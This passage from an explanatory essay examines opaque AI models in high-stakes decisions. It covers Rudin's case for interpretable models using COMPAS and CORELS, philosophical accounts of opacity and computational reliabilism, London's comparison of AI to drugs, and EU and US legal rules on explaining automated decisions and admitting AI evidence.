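For a model with only three inputs, it is about 3%. Judges also have to combine a score with facts that it isn't based on. The COMPAS score doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

Companies often explain a black box by building a simpler model that imitates its answers. Rudin points out that if the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it gives a false picture of the other 10%. It can also reach the same answers in a different way. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a model that included race to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks that conclusion didn't follow, because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and COMPAS might be using only those.

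Her best evidence on accuracy is a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years, and this is all of it:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
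- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Florida data, these rules made both kinds of error about as often as COMPAS. Rudin found something similar when predicting failures in New York's electricity grid. On a fixed set of data, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. The team gained more from being able to read the models, which let it find and correct faults in the data.

Rudin proposes that the law ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

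Rudin says the documentation for COMPAS suggests that people could read the model if the company published it. COMPAS is therefore a poor example of reasoning that no one *can* follow. The case supports disclosure, but it shows little about networks that remain incomprehensible after their owners publish every number in them.

Her claim about accuracy is also strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and previous offences. She argues that image-recognition systems can be made partly readable without losing accuracy, and in 2018 she had never come across a high-stakes task that needed a complete black box. But nobody has found a short list of rules that predicts protein shapes as well as AlphaFold does, or that can read a patient's notes as a language model can.

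When a black box is more accurate, Rudin's proposed ban doesn't apply. A hospital would then have to compare how well doctors do with each model, not just how accurate the models are on their own. Suppose a black box misses 20 of every 1,000 cancers and a readable model misses 30. If doctors catch none of the black box's misses but more than ten of the readable model's, the readable model is the better choice. They might not catch that many, since people often accept wrong answers that come with clear reasoning.

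A readable model can also go wrong when conditions change. If the police in Broward County started arresting many more people for minor offences, more residents would have over three previous offences, and the last of the arrest rules might predict too many arrests. But someone who knew about the change could see in advance which rule might fail, whereas with a black box they might have to wait for the mistakes.

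### Opacity and reliability

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of opacity in 2009. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being they are. A proof can therefore be opaque to a student but not to a teacher, and it can stop being opaque to the student once someone rewrites it. A calculation with a trillion steps is essentially opaque to any human, because nobody lives long enough to go through it.

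Durán and Formanek break opacity into two parts in *Grounds for trust* (2019). To justify a result by following the process, a person must have access to the steps and be able to survey them. A company that hides its model's traces denies its users access. Disclosure would fix that, but it wouldn't make the steps any easier to survey. No one could survey the 17.4 million lines of the Riemann proof, even though anyone could download it.

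They then argue that following the process is not the only way to justify a result. They build on reliabilism, a theory that Alvin Goldman, who later wrote about how novices should choose between experts, set out in 1979. In outline:

1. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs.
2. A computer process can be reliable even if no one can follow it.
3. So a belief that comes from such a process can be justified.

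Most people know very little about how their eyes work, but someone who sees a dog in good light is justified in believing that a dog is there. Durán and Formanek apply this idea to computer simulations and call their view computational reliabilism. They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: checks on the program and on how well its results fit measurements, tests of whether the results hold when the assumptions change, the track record of similar simulations, and the judgment of experts.

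They wrote about simulations, such as those that forecast weather, and think the idea could extend to other uses of computers that have suitable methods. Engineers can check whether a weather simulation correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, but there are no such equations for a language model's legal or medical answer. Judging a language model therefore depends more on comparing its answers with known ones.

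A long-standing objection to reliabilism is that reliability alone doesn't seem to justify a belief. In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who is perfectly clairvoyant about certain things but has no evidence that he, or anyone, has such a power. One day Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the US president is in New York. BonJour thought this belief would still be irrational. A user who had tested a machine would be better off than Norman, because they would have evidence that it was reliable. But then that evidence seems to provide much of the justification for trusting the machine, and a user who hadn't looked at it would be in Norman's position.

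The generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed in 1998, is more serious in practice. Any process belongs to many types, and each type can have a different reliability. The invented model that diagnosed pneumonia from a mark left by portable X-ray scanners was right 95% of the time at Hospital A, 50% at Hospital B and 72.5% at the two combined. It is not obvious which figure is the reliability of the process that produced a particular diagnosis. Only the 50% should matter for a patient at Hospital B, but someone who doesn't know that the model relies on the mark can't tell that the hospital matters so much.

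So computational reliabilism justifies trusting a system under new conditions only if someone has tested it under those conditions or has good reason to think the change makes no difference. The best such reason often comes from knowing something about how the system works. Durán and Karin Jongsma added another limit in a 2021 article about medical AI. They argued that a doctor may be justified in believing a reliable machine's output and still need further reasons before acting on it, because the right treatment also depends on what the patient wants.

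### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Designers of early medical computer programs wanted them to justify their advice with the principles of medicine, as a good doctor would. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that this sets a higher standard for machines than medicine sets for itself:

1. Doctors are right to use treatments that are known to work, even when nobody knows how they work.
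2. An accurate but opaque AI system is like such a treatment.
3. So doctors may be right to use the system too.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. They still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. London thinks that when knowledge of causes is as patchy as it is in medicine, the ability to explain a result can matter less than the ability to produce it and confirm it by testing.

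Explanations that make sense can also be dangerous. After a heart attack, patients with extra, irregular heartbeats are more likely to die. Doctors therefore gave them drugs that suppress such heartbeats, and anyone could follow the reasoning. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo. By 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5%).

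The comparison with drugs is weakest when the only evidence for an AI system is its accuracy on past records. A drug trial shows what happens when doctors give patients the drug, but a model can fit past records well and still be dangerous to act on, like the one that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. An AI system that resembled aspirin would have been through a trial in which randomly chosen doctors used it and the rest did not. London himself would restrict each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

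A drug that did well in a trial may still work differently in other patients, such as children, but its molecule stays the same and human biology changes very slowly. A hospital can change its scanners or admission rules in a week, and AI companies replace their models every few months. A successful trial of an AI system therefore goes out of date much faster, so hospitals would have to keep testing the system after they started using it.

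### Why accuracy is not a reason

Nobody is wronged when a machine proves the Riemann hypothesis without explaining itself. It is different when a bank refuses a loan or a court keeps someone in prison. The argument that people are owed reasons in such cases goes like this:

1. People should be able to contest decisions that seriously affect them.
2. They can't do so effectively without knowing the grounds for the decision.
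3. So whoever makes the decision owes them those grounds.

A high accuracy rate doesn't answer this argument. Suppose a lender's model assesses 10,000 people and is right about 95% of them. The lender can truthfully tell the other 500 that the model is 95% accurate, but that doesn't help any of them show that it was wrong about them. If the lender instead says that its records show an unpaid debt of €3,000, someone wrongly linked to that debt can prove that it belongs to another person with the same name.

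An accurate decision can also be wrong for other reasons. A model might predict repayment better by using applicants' ethnic origin, but many countries forbid lenders to use it. A person who knew only the model's accuracy would have no way to object.

Reasons are useful to the applicant only if the decision depended on them. If the lender names the €3,000 debt but the model relied on the applicant's postcode, correcting the record won't change the result. The reasons given for a decision therefore have to be the ones it was based on, because a justification written afterwards can lead the applicant to fix the wrong thing. A proof doesn't have to meet this requirement, since one written after the fact is as good as any other.

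These duties can conflict with accuracy. If an opaque model is better at finding people who need urgent help, refusing to use it may harm more people than it protects. But a duty to give reasons doesn't have to rule out opaque models, as European law now shows.

### What European law requires

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court enforcing the ruling asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice.

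In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the CJEU decided that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that this applies when another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to offer someone a contract.

The CJEU ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had used to reach the result, but didn't have to disclose its algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The CJEU thought a complicated formula would not be a clear enough explanation. If a company says the information would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides in private what the customer may see.

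The CJEU also suggested that a company could tell a customer how different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might say, "Your score was 54. Without the unpaid phone bill it would have been 63, and the minimum is 60." The company can calculate this by rerunning the model without the bill, even if nobody can follow the model's computation. Such an explanation accurately shows what the result depends on, but not why an unpaid bill affects the score so much.

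Rudin thinks this kind of explanation usually isn't good enough for high-stakes decisions. The smallest change that would reverse a decision differs from person to person, and the explanation can't reflect relevant facts the model never received. Both points are fair, but the Austrian customer would have learned more from one such sentence than she did from the refusal.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. People can demand a clear explanation when a company or public body uses the output of a "high-risk" AI system to make a decision about them. Annex III lists these systems, which include those for hiring, credit scoring and assessing claims for public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person thinks harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision,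 but it doesn't have to describe the model's internal reasoning. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so people will probably use it mainly for decisions that a person makes with a machine's help, which the GDPR may not cover.

It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act as amended in July 2026. Most of the Act, including Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the amendment delayed the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk, which now apply from 2 December 2027. A company could argue that until then there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to apply to. An applicant could reply that lawmakers listed the parts they wanted to delay and left Article 86 out.

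### Machine evidence in American courts

A similar dispute in the United States concerns what juries may hear. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert witness's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule also covers an AI tool that an expert relies on, but it doesn't clearly cover a witness who only ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works.

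Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same standards to AI output that a party presents without an expert. The federal judges' advisory committee on evidence published a draft for comment in August 2025. The committee revised the draft in May 2026 but decided not to move it forward yet, according to its chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The new version would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances.

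Under the committee's draft note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually find that its method hasn't been shown to be reliable. The party offering the evidence could overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by presenting studies that show a low error rate. Courts would also consider whether the system had been tested in circumstances similar to the case, and whether people independent of its developer had evaluated it. The draft makes rejection the default but permits reliance under conditions much like Durán and Formanek's.

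A low error rate can still mislead a jury. Suppose a facial recognition program wrongly matches one innocent person in 10,000. If the police search a database of a million people, it will match about 100 innocent people. Even if it also finds the culprit, each match has only about a 1% chance of being the right person. A defendant could explain this to the jury only if he knew how the police had used the program. The revised draft would require advance notice of AI evidence so that the other side has a fair chance to answer it, although Furman acknowledges that nobody can cross-examine a machine.

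Lawyers disagree about whether the rule is necessary or workable. The American Civil Liberties Union told the committee that unreliable AI evidence was already a problem, especially in criminal trials. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that critics of the original draft feared it could cover ordinary location data and security footage, and that paying for experts would favour richer parties. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), experts at a committee meeting on 15 October 2026 struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software.

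In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. It may never take effect, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin hopes to use the existing hearsay rule instead, although the committee doubts that it applies to machines. According to his abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule for now squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant committed the crime.
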